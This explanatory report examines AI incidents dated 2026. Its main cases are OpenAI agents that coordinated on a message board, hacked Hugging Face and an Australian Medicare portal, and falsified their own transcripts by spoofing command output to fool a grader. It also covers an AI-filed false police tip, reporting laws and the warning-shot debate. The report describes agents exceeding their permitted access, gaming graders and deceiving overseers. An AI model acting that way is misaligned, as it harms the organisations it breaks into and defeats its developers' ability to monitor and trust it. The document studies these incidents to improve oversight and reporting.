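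For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search, some of which the investigators already had. This brought coverage to just over 90%. The investigators learned only then that agents had falsified some of their own records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have published a report on a selected minority of the evidence.

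The agents falsified the records to fool an automated grader, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. Their best method made an agent appear to run one command while it ran another. In one trial, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output reads "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. Every case they found was an obvious small test, but they could not rule out subtler ones, since successful falsification might leave no trace.

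The message board provided a partial check on the transcripts. In a final sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action that had posted 93 of them and a likely author for six more. An agent that wanted to hide a message would have had to alter both records. But agents had gained administrator control of the machines that ran the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, so they could have altered the board too.

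Hugging Face's evidence is more independent because it comes from another company's systems. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents discovering around then that their stolen credentials no longer worked. A fault in OpenAI's records would be unlikely to produce that match.

The investigation found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigation also corrected the usual account of the motive. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. The Decoder had reported that they wanted to steal test answers, but they had already worked out how to generate those.

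Other claims rest on OpenAI's word. The investigators could not confirm that agents first took control of Artifactory on 26 June, or that nothing critical happened between then and 6 July. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They did not see OpenAI's report before it and their own were published on 26 August, so they have not vouched for it.

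The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first analysis might have overstated the concern. This made the error worse, and even agreement between the two would have been weak corroboration because they were copies of the same model.

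Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen the period and limited the questions, could redact the findings, and could decline to invite the investigators back. Some argued that the law should require access after serious incidents, as it does for transport accidents. The investigators concede that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

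These terms weaken some parts of the report more than others. OpenAI is unlikely to have added embarrassing facts, so the findings about hundreds of cooperating agents and falsified records are credible. But the terms excluded some subjects, such as what the agents did after 13 July, and the fact that the report doesn't mention problems there is not reassuring. In OpenAI's favour, it twice invited the investigators back, and the additional data made their findings more alarming.

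### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, an agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Its task was to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found the intrusion when it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released to the Australian parliament:

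| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email |
| 14 September | They start checking the flaw and strengthening the system |
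| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists |

OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days to tell the agency. The company apologised for the intrusion and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that OpenAI admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

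By this account, OpenAI already had evidence of the intrusion but was waiting for a complete picture. Even a doubtful finding would have justified an email. A false alarm would have taken up some of the agency's staff time, whereas the delay left a real flaw open for another month, during which somebody else could have found it.

The agency could also corroborate the finding much more easily than OpenAI could. It strengthened the system without waiting for confirmation, and confirmed the flaw four days after its staff noticed the email. Notifying a system's owner is often the quickest way to check a warning, because the owner can examine the system directly.

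The extra month did not make OpenAI's account reliable. Its September email said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but according to IT-Online, its later statement lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. Officials were also too reassuring about three other government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the activity there "entirely normal". OpenAI later said agents had used an exposed access key at one site and had tried to bypass access controls at another. OpenAI would have served the government better by reporting promptly and correcting the report later, since its late report needed correcting anyway.

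News coverage of the breach also shows how a single source can look like several. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) and Information Age both reported that there was no evidence of access to patient records, but both attributed this to OpenAI's own review, so they count as one source. The government's forensic investigation could be a second if it examines the portal's own records.

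Some of the delay was unrelated to doubts about the warning. OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours, and Information Age reports that nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach. Marles described the breach's impact as relatively minor, so the main damage was probably to the government's trust in OpenAI. The same delay could have done far more harm if the portal had held patient records.

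### The Tumbler Ridge referral

Before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI's staff faced a harder choice when they debated whether to refer a user to the police. A mistaken email about a security flaw wastes some time, but a mistaken referral can bring armed officers to an innocent person's door. A company therefore has good reason to want stronger evidence before contacting the police.

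However, a company may never get that evidence by waiting. It can reread a user's conversations, but it cannot interview the user's family or find out whether the user owns a gun, as the police can. If the company insists on corroboration that only the police could obtain before referring a user to them, it has in effect decided never to make a referral.

A company's own review can still help. Suppose an automated filter flags 1,000 users, one of whom is planning an attack (these figures are invented). Referring all of them would expose 999 innocent people to police attention. If trained staff could narrow the group to 20 without losing the dangerous user, each referral would have a 5% chance of identifying that user. The company could reasonably refer all 20 if it thought preventing an attack was more than about 20 times as important as sparing one person a mistaken referral, assuming the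 police could stop the attack.

Requiring a threat to be imminent raises a separate problem, because a threat can be credible even if the attack is several months away. Such a threat is less urgent, but the police have more time to check it discreetly.

### When to wait for corroboration

Before waiting for a second source, a recipient should ask which decisions it could change. In the example, one warning already justifies an investigation, so the investigation should start at once. The decision to pause can wait for a second independent warning, which would change it. If the threshold for withdrawing a model were 30%, a second half-trusted warning would not be enough, and the developer would need better evidence.

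Developers and regulators can usually record a warning, preserve the logs, investigate, and tell the people whose systems may be affected before the warning is corroborated. Long pauses, withdrawals and public accusations should usually wait for corroboration, unless the danger is already likely or severe enough to justify them. A mistaken notice to a system's owner is easy to correct, but a mistaken public accusation may not be.

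Waiting for a second source is worthwhile only if enough of the damage can still be prevented afterward. Of the 1,040 cases where the first source warns, 60 are dangerous, and each of those would cause 10 units of damage. The developer would lose 600 units by ignoring every warning and 1,040 by pausing every time, at 1 unit per pause. If it waited and paused only when the second source agreed, it would lose 290 units to the 290 pauses and 150 to the 15 dangers it missed, for a total loss of 440. This assumes that the wait itself does no harm.

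If a third of the damage in the other 45 dangerous cases occurred during the wait, the total would rise to 590, hardly better than ignoring the warnings. The second report therefore has to arrive before much more than a third of the damage is done. To set that deadline, the developer would have to estimate how quickly the damage could spread.

When damage could come quickly, a short pause during the check may be better than either waiting or a full pause. If stopping a test for an hour means losing 0.05 units, and the warning has a 5.8% chance of being right, the stop is worthwhile when the test could do more than about 0.9 units of damage in that hour. In the attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues put about 11 hours between the first agent reading files on the company's servers and another running its own code there, so a check that took a day would have come too late.

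A deadline also needs a default in case no answer arrives. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, the default is to pause. The default for notifying others should be to send what is known and correct it later. Fischer and Presta describe legal deadlines that work this way. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. OpenAI's 29 days would have exceeded all of these limits, but the laws define incidents narrowly, and no AI break-out so far has clearly met their definitions.

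A strict deadline is unnecessary when waiting cannot make the damage worse. OpenAI had shut down the main model behind the Hugging Face attack before the outside investigators arrived, so the investigators could take extra time to obtain the missing transcripts.

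## How regulators handle reports they cannot verify

Drug regulators receive far more reports of harm than they can check. A patient who faints after taking a new pill may blame the pill, although the cause could have been hot weather or another medicine. Britain's medicines regulator accepts such reports from patients as well as doctors through its Yellow Card scheme. It looks for harms reported unusually often with one drug, which it can do without deciding which patients are right.

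### Counting doubtful reports

The British regulator uses a measure called the proportional reporting ratio, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. The ratio divides the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular harm by the share of reports on other drugs that mention it. If 20 of the 200 reports on one drug mention liver damage (10%), and 100 of the 10,000 reports on all other drugs do (1%), the ratio is 10.

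Evans, Waller and Davis proposed the usual screening rule in 2001. A drug and a harm produce a signal if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared is a statistic that measures how far the counts are from those expected if people reported the harm equally often for every drug. Chance alone would put it above 4 slightly less than one time in 20. In the example, the expected number of liver damage reports among the 200 is two or three, and chi-squared is about 137.

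*Osilodrostat Safety Profile*, a study of a hormone drug, calls these conditions Evans' criteria. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* also corrects for the number of comparisons, because checking thousands of drugs and harms will produce some signals by chance.

The ratio can stay the same despite many mistaken reports if the mistakes are equally common for every drug. If half of all the reports of liver damage were wrong, the true counts would be 10 of 200 and 50 of 10,000, and the ratio would still be 10. Mistakes about a single drug distort the ratio more. Suppose 18 of the 20 reports came from healthy people who had seen a lawyer's advertisement. Without them, the count would be 2 of 182, and the ratio would fall to 1.1.

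A ratio can be high even if the drug does not cause the harm. The patients may have an illness that damages the liver, or their doctors may have read about the danger and started reporting more cases. The ratio also depends on what else people report. Suppose a second drug has as many users and also has 20 reports of liver damage, but has 1,980 other complaints instead of 180. Its ratio is only 1, although its users report liver damage just as often.

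*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* describes a signal as a potential safety concern that needs further investigation. When Evans and his colleagues tried their rule on 15 newly marketed drugs, they got 481 signals. About 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed more study. A regulator can study those while the drug stays on the market, so it can start without trusting the reports very much.

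### The complaints about Bernard Madoff

Counting complaints is of little use when there are only a few. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, received only a handful of detailed complaints about Bernard Madoff before his investment business collapsed in December 2008. The business was a Ponzi scheme, which uses money from new investors to pay the supposed profits of earlier ones.

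Harry Markopolos, the rival whose complaints proved correct, worked for a Boston firm that wanted to match Madoff's returns. He concluded that nobody could earn them honestly and first told the SEC so in 2000. In 2005 he sent it a memo listing about 30 reasons for suspicion. One was that Madoff's supposed strategy would have required more stock options than existed on the exchange.

In a 2009 report, the SEC's inspector general examined why the agency had failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud despite Harry Markopolos's warnings. The SEC's Boston staff had vouched for Markopolos, but the New York investigators who took the case in 2005 were sceptical from the start. He was neither an investor with Madoff nor an employee, and they thought he might be after a reward. He offered calculations instead of documents from inside the business. Madoff was also prominent on Wall Street and did not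 match their idea of a swindler.

The investigators nevertheless opened a case and questioned Madoff in May 2006. He gave them his account number at the Depository Trust Company, which keeps records of who holds American shares, but they never asked the company about the account. Madoff later told the inspector general that he had expected to be caught within days, because one enquiry would have shown that the account held far fewer shares than he claimed. The inspector general concluded that the investigators could have exposed the fraud by checking Madoff's trades with an independent third party.

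Doubts about Markopolos did not justify skipping the check with the Depository Trust Company, whose answer would not have depended on his motives or on whether he was right. Asking would have taken very little time. Instead, the investigators relied heavily on Madoff's own explanations, even after catching him in contradictions. A regulator that cannot judge a complainant can still ask who holds relevant records that the accused does not control.

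### What AI developers have to report

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since passed laws of their own:

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" |
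| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours |

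act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the European duty to report, and DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident. The EU's Code of Practice adds more exact deadlines, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. Companies that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) puts the longest deadline at 15 days. After that, companies must send updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

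Developers do not always have to be certain before they report. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The reporting period starts once the provider sees a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, and Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, notes that the first report may be incomplete. This is a sensible way to treat a doubtful finding, and it would have suited OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare break-in.

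The break-ins of 2026 may nonetheless fall outside all four laws. Fischer and Presta point out that the attack on Hugging Face killed and injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and arguably did no serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this attack, but that developers may not have to report future ones.

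California's rule on deception comes closest to covering the attack, because it doesn't require that anyone was hurt. OpenAI's agents falsified records to fool an automated grader. But the rule applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that fooling a grader in small trials did not show such an increase in risk.

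It is also unclear whether the laws apply during testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. Legal experts therefore doubt that it covers the break-ins, but a Commission official said the act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. The official's reading fits the danger better, because a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model was for sale.

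### A stress test of reporting rules

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined which incidents such rules would catch. They drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. Under these criteria, five cases warranted international coordination ("escalate"), two warranted information sharing ("alert"), and three warranted no international response ("discard").

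The criteria worked well for a sudden, severe event with a clear cause, such as a spying campaign in which Chinese-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude. They worked less well for many small harms. In one case, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. No single image would have met the threshold for severity, so the researchers had to assess them together. Even then, the case did not reach the required level in any one category of harm on a numerically defined scale, so its inclusion among the five cases depends partly on the researchers' judgement.

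Two of the discarded cases are the most relevant to doubtful warnings. In one, Indian authorities had disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. The other was the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which the researchers discarded because OpenAI's model had not caused it, though the company might have been able to warn the police. These decisions are reasonable for international coordination, but a national regulator that copied the criteria would discard such reports at the first step, even though it could ask the developer for the relevant conversations.

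Gomez and colleagues also compared their criteria with the AI Act and SB 53 and found that both laws mostly require reports only after harm occurs, even when the developer can see the danger but not its consequences. If someone steals a model's weights, for example, the developer may know about the theft but never learn what the thief did with them. The World Health Organization has a better rule for smallpox, which countries must report from the first case. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that reports on high-risk systems should act as an early warning, but they can hardly do so if they are required only after harm occurs.

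Both laws also fall short by treating incidents one at a time. SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk counts only the damage from a single incident, so it would not cover a series of smaller breaches with the same origin. European financial firms, by contrast, must add up computer failures that share a cause.

Ten incidents are too few to show how often any set of rules would fail, and other assessors might have classified some differently. But the criticism of the two laws depends on their wording, which readers can check.

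### The European investigation

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their models' break-ins before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August.

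In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating both companies. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified the report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that the office had asked developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of how people use models, but did not name the companies.

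"Insufficient" could mean that the AI Office disbelieved the documents, or only that they left out information it needed. Neither is a finding that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law, and Hardwareluxx reported no such finding and no penalty. The office's request for more information makes sense in either case, because it is much less burdensome than a fine or a ban and so requires much less certainty.

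A formal request can also make a company's answers more credible. Mondaq explains that each request must set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The company therefore risks more by lying than when it volunteered documents. If the answers are still inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

The AI Office is asking the companies about their own conduct, as the SEC asked Madoff about his. An independent check would use records that OpenAI does not control, such as Hugging Face's logs of the attack. The office could compare those records with OpenAI's answers before deciding whether it needs to test the model. Testing would take longer and might not show what happened in July.

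Developers also have some choice over which incidents they formally report to the AI Office. From May to early July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a message board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) confirms that OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, which supports the researchers' view that the agents were OpenAI's.

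OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. A regulator that receives no report therefore cannot conclude that nothing happened.

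### Attempted intrusions in Canada

On 28 September 2026, Transluce told the Canadian government about attempts to hack a Library and Archives Canada website. The laboratory was much more confident that AI agents had made the attempts than it was about whose agents they were.

The government said it was aware of reports of suspected AI agent activity and had found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems, according to the Associated Press. This is consistent with Transluce's report, which said the attempts had apparently failed. The government also began a review, and OpenAI said it was in contact with the officials responsible.

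Government staff could start by searching the website's logs for the attempts and fixing any weaknesses, even without knowing whether the agents belonged to OpenAI or somebody else. They would need to know the source before penalising a company or asking it to stop its agents. OpenAI could help identify the source by searching its own records for the same dates and addresses, and the two sets of logs together would be much better evidence than either alone.

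Transluce reported the attempts about four months after the first one, which may have made them harder to check, because many organisations delete detailed server logs after a few weeks or months. A government that receives a report like this should preserve its logs immediately, even if it doubts the report, because it cannot recover them once they are deleted.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

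The false murder tip from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 tested the opposite skill, recognising a worthless report. Marking the tip as spam was correct, but the Associated Press does not say why it was flagged. A filter that detected a sign of automation would be more reassuring than one that also discards many real tips.

Anthropic disclosed the episode nearly 12 weeks later and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. None of the reporting laws clearly covers a single false tip that harms nobody, but many such tips could make a tip line useless. Suppose the police receive 1,000 tips a year, 50 of them useful, and a filter discards 10% of the useful tips and 80% of the rest. Detectives would read 235 tips, 45 of them useful, or about one in five. If AI agents sent another 9,000 false tips and the filter discarded 80% of those too, detectives would read 2,035 tips,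 only about one in 45 of them useful.

The police could tighten the filter, but it would discard more of the useful tips. They could instead make each tip slightly harder to send, for instance by asking for a phone number, but this would deter some witnesses who want to stay anonymous. Regulators that invite the public to report AI incidents will have the same problem. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes an online complaint tool that the AI Office already has for people and businesses.

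### Counting AI incidents

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected public reports of AI systems that appeared to deceive people or defy their instructions. The researchers searched the social network X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that contained screenshots or links to conversations. The search returned about 3.4 million posts, which a language model filtered down to 183,420. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored these from 0 to 9. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those that described the same event, leaving 698 incidents.

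Incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7 over the same period, so growing interest in the subject probably does not explain the whole increase. Most incidents did limited or reversible damage, though some agents deleted databases or years of personal files.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to the Yellow Card scheme, which is also useful despite doubts about individual reports. They instructed Claude to mark down jokes, advertisements, implausible claims and behaviour that might be an ordinary error. They also preferred evidence that is hard to fake, such as a public link to a conversation hosted by the chatbot company, because nobody can edit its text as they could a screenshot. But a user can still coax a model into saying something alarming and leave out the context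 when sharing the link.

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 of the posts. Claude agreed with their combined scores slightly better (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) than they agreed with each other (0.70). This shows that Claude applied the scoring rules much as a person would, but it is little evidence that the posts were genuine, because a skilful forgery could have fooled both Claude and the experts.

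The total also depends heavily on the minimum score the researchers chose. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the score for cases with clear evidence but some weakness, such as doubts about credibility. A minimum of 6 would have left 182. The trend would matter more to a regulator than the total, as long as the scoring stayed the same from month to month.

#### Duplicate reports

Multiple posts about the same incident can create a false signal. Suppose that two of 100 reports on an AI model concern deleted files, the same 2% as for other models. If 20 people repost one of them and nobody notices the duplicates, the count becomes 22 of 120, and the proportional reporting ratio rises from 1 to about 9.

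Removing duplicates can cause the opposite mistake, which is to count several incidents as one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged groups of posts if they concerned the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days and used sufficiently similar language. But a real fault in a product would also produce a series of similar reports. If six customers of the same company lost their files in the same way, the method might count them as one incident. A regulator could avoid this by asking people for an account number and the date and time of the incident, which a researcher reading public posts usually cannot do.

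#### Fabricated reports

A few invented reports can produce a signal about a product that people rarely complain about. If three of a new model's 50 reports described a harm that appeared in 1% of reports on other models, the ratio would be 6 and chi-squared would be about 12. Those figures would meet the usual screening rule even if a competitor had invented all three reports. A chatbot could write them in seconds, and the Philadelphia tip shows that a model may file a false report without being asked.

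Unverified reports would do little damage if regulators used them only to start an inquiry. A regulator could contact the people who sent the reports, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest when the use of the data warrants it. It could also ask the developer to find the conversations in its logs. The developer has an interest in saying that it found nothing, so it would help to have links to the conversations and, if a model reportedly deleted a company's files, that company's records.

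#### Unknown usage totals

Incident counts can also mislead because outsiders rarely know how much people use each model. If one model has 40 reported incidents and another has 10, but the first has ten times as many users, its rate of reported incidents per user is less than half the other's. The increase from 65 incidents to 319 is hard to interpret for the same reason. If people used AI agents five times as much by the end of the period, the agents may have behaved no worse than before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that greater use could explain part of the rise.

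The proportional reporting ratio avoids some of this difficulty because it compares one kind of report with others about the same product. Suppose 40 of 400 reports on one model describe deleted files, compared with 100 of 5,000 on all other models. The shares are 10% and 2%, so the ratio is 5, however many people use each model. But programmers give AI models access to files more often than other people, so a model popular with programmers would have a high ratio even if it were unusually careful with files. A fairer comparison would include only models that people use for programming.

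Drugs are easier to compare than AI models in other ways. A pill's ingredients stay the same for years, but a developer may change a model every few weeks without changing its name, so reports about the old version would count against the new one. There are also no agreed categories for the harm models cause. Gomez and colleagues note that OpenAI publishes figures on users who show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic measures whether conversations leave people less able to make their own decisions. These figures overlap but cannot be added together.

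Regulators could solve part of the problem by requiring developers to supply usage totals and version numbers. Gomez and colleagues recommend standard categories of harm and continuous monitoring, with an alert when the rate rises unusually far above normal. This would suit frequent, minor misbehaviour, such as agents deleting files or lying about having finished a task. But the smallpox rule is better for dangers such as the theft of a model's weights or an attack on a power station. One credible report of these should be enough to start an investigation, because a regulator that waited for a third case would have let two happen without responding.

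## Whether a public incident persuades those who doubted the warnings

Some people who expect AI to become extremely dangerous hope that a smaller accident, which they call a warning shot, will convince everyone else in time. For that to work, four things must happen. A limited incident must come before any catastrophe. People must notice it and know that AI caused it. They must take it as evidence of the larger danger. Those with power must then do something that reduces the danger. If each step had a 70% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only about 24%. Anyone who plans to wait for stronger evidence before acting makes much the same assumptions.

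### Whether a smaller incident comes first

Early writers on AI safety, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, doubted that there would be any warning. A system capable of seizing power might behave well until it was sure of success, so people would see no failed attempt beforehand.

Others reply that developers now replace their models every few months, so a model that expected its successor to have different goals might act before it was ready. Models are also much better at some things than others, so one that hacks well might misjudge its chances of getting away with it. The break-ins of 2026 support this reply, since the agents misbehaved visibly long before they could have caused a catastrophe. But the break-ins can't rule out that other models are hiding successfully, because those models would have caused no known incidents.

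An incident can also come too late to help. A severe pandemic that AI helped to cause might keep governments too busy to regulate AI, while developers carried on as before.

### Whether people notice it and blame AI

If an AI system in charge of life-support machines killed several thousand patients, one hospital might blame a power cut, another might blame a faulty software update, and a victim's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public might already believe in a different one. The cause of a pandemic would be even harder to trace. Scientists still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI's help might carry no sign of it.

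Incidents seem to attract attention more for disrupting daily life than for being technically serious. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped the flow and drivers rushed to buy petrol. Hackers who cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 attracted much less attention abroad.

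The Hugging Face breach was easy to attribute because OpenAI said its own models were responsible. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter article from August 2026, asks why this incident caused alarm when earlier ones had not. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Soon afterwards, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of records from nine Mexican government agencies, and there was little reaction. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from a test and posted on public web pages, but the disclosure was deep in a 244-page document.

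The article suggests that the Hugging Face breach may have got more attention partly because the developer stressed how much it mattered. That would explain why the Mythos escape was neglected, but not why interest in the Chinese campaign faded within a month, since Anthropic had publicised that too. Another difference is that nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, whereas people directed the Chinese and Mexican attacks, so officials could regard those as familiar crimes committed with a new tool.

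### Whether doubters change their minds

The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same incident can look like a narrow escape to one person and a minor, easily fixed bug to another. By definition, a warning shot stops short of disaster, so a doubter can always say the outcome shows that the danger was exaggerated.

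Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Sydney could not carry out its threats, so people found them funny. Microsoft patched the chatbot, and users got used to its outbursts. Gwern expects other early signs of danger to look equally amateurish, like a small child threatening to kill someone. People who demand a warning shot before worrying may therefore fail to recognise one.

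A single event can be evidence of a larger danger even though, as Gwern rightly says, people can explain it away. Suppose two people agree that a breach like the one at Hugging Face had a 60% chance of happening if AI models were becoming dangerously hard to control, and a 20% chance if they were not. A sceptic who had thought the danger 10% likely should raise that to 25%, and someone who had thought it 90% likely should raise that to about 96%. They would still disagree strongly, and the sceptic would not be unreasonable.

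Doubters could guard against explaining an incident away by saying beforehand what would change their minds. If a minister wrote in June that secret cooperation between AI agents would worry him, he could not easily dismiss a case of it in August as a bug. Developers do something similar when they set thresholds in advance for which test results count as dangerous.

Doubters also have some reason to distrust the people who interpret incidents. A researcher who already believes that AI could kill everyone may be tempted to exaggerate an ambiguous event, because the stakes seem to justify it. If the event turns out to be trivial, the researcher's next warning will be less credible.

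### Whether the response reduces the danger

Leaders who accept that AI is dangerous may still respond by building more of it. When Anthropic disclosed the Chinese hacking campaign, it argued that the abilities the attackers used also made Claude crucial for defence. A government that watched a rival win battles with AI-controlled drones would probably want the same kind of drones.

Sceptics worry that an AI accident could lead to restrictions that do more harm than good. For example, people seem to mind deaths caused by self-driving cars more than deaths caused by human drivers, so they might reject a technology that saves lives.

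Some writers on AI safety argue for preparing in advance because the response to an incident could be good or bad, and people who have already drafted laws and explained the danger to officials may be able to influence it. Critics of the warning-shot argument largely agree, since they object to its supporters relying on an accident to persuade people. They also find it callous to hope for one. Those who prepare would need to be careful not to manufacture or exaggerate incidents.

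An accident can also be useful without persuading anybody. The public already wants safe aircraft, but investigators still study each crash in detail so that engineers can prevent the next one. AI developers could learn from break-ins in the same way, even if no politician changed position.

### Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19

Past disasters offer some evidence about when a shock leads to international agreement. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet Union admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments negotiated two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. They could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had nuclear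 experts and treaty lawyers, and included the Soviet Union.

Action on the ozone layer took longer. In 1974 two chemists proposed that industrial chemicals called CFCs were destroying it, and manufacturers fought off regulation for a decade. The discovery of a hole over Antarctica in 1985 made the problem urgent, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then a UN agency had done preparatory work for a treaty, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. Countries have since phased out 98% of the substances that deplete ozone.

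COVID-19 killed millions of people, but governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. The agreement, adopted in 2025, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. Arguments over the origin of the virus made cooperation between the United States and China harder.

These cases suggest five conditions that make agreement more likely:

- an established institution that can bring governments together and draft a treaty
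- a clear cause
- harm that crosses borders
- political incentives to cooperate
- a solution that is ready to use

The evidence for these conditions is weak, because five conditions can explain almost any outcome in a handful of famous cases, especially when the person judging them knows how each case ended. Comparing nuclear accidents is more informative, because the same agency existed throughout. Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released little radiation in 1979 and led to no treaty. Fukushima had the same severity rating in 2011 as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding plan. However, governments had already signed the two Chernobyl conventions, so they had less left to agree on.

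A treaty is also a narrow measure of success, because an accident that seems to change little can improve the response to the next one. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants, and after Chernobyl that institute became the model for an international association.

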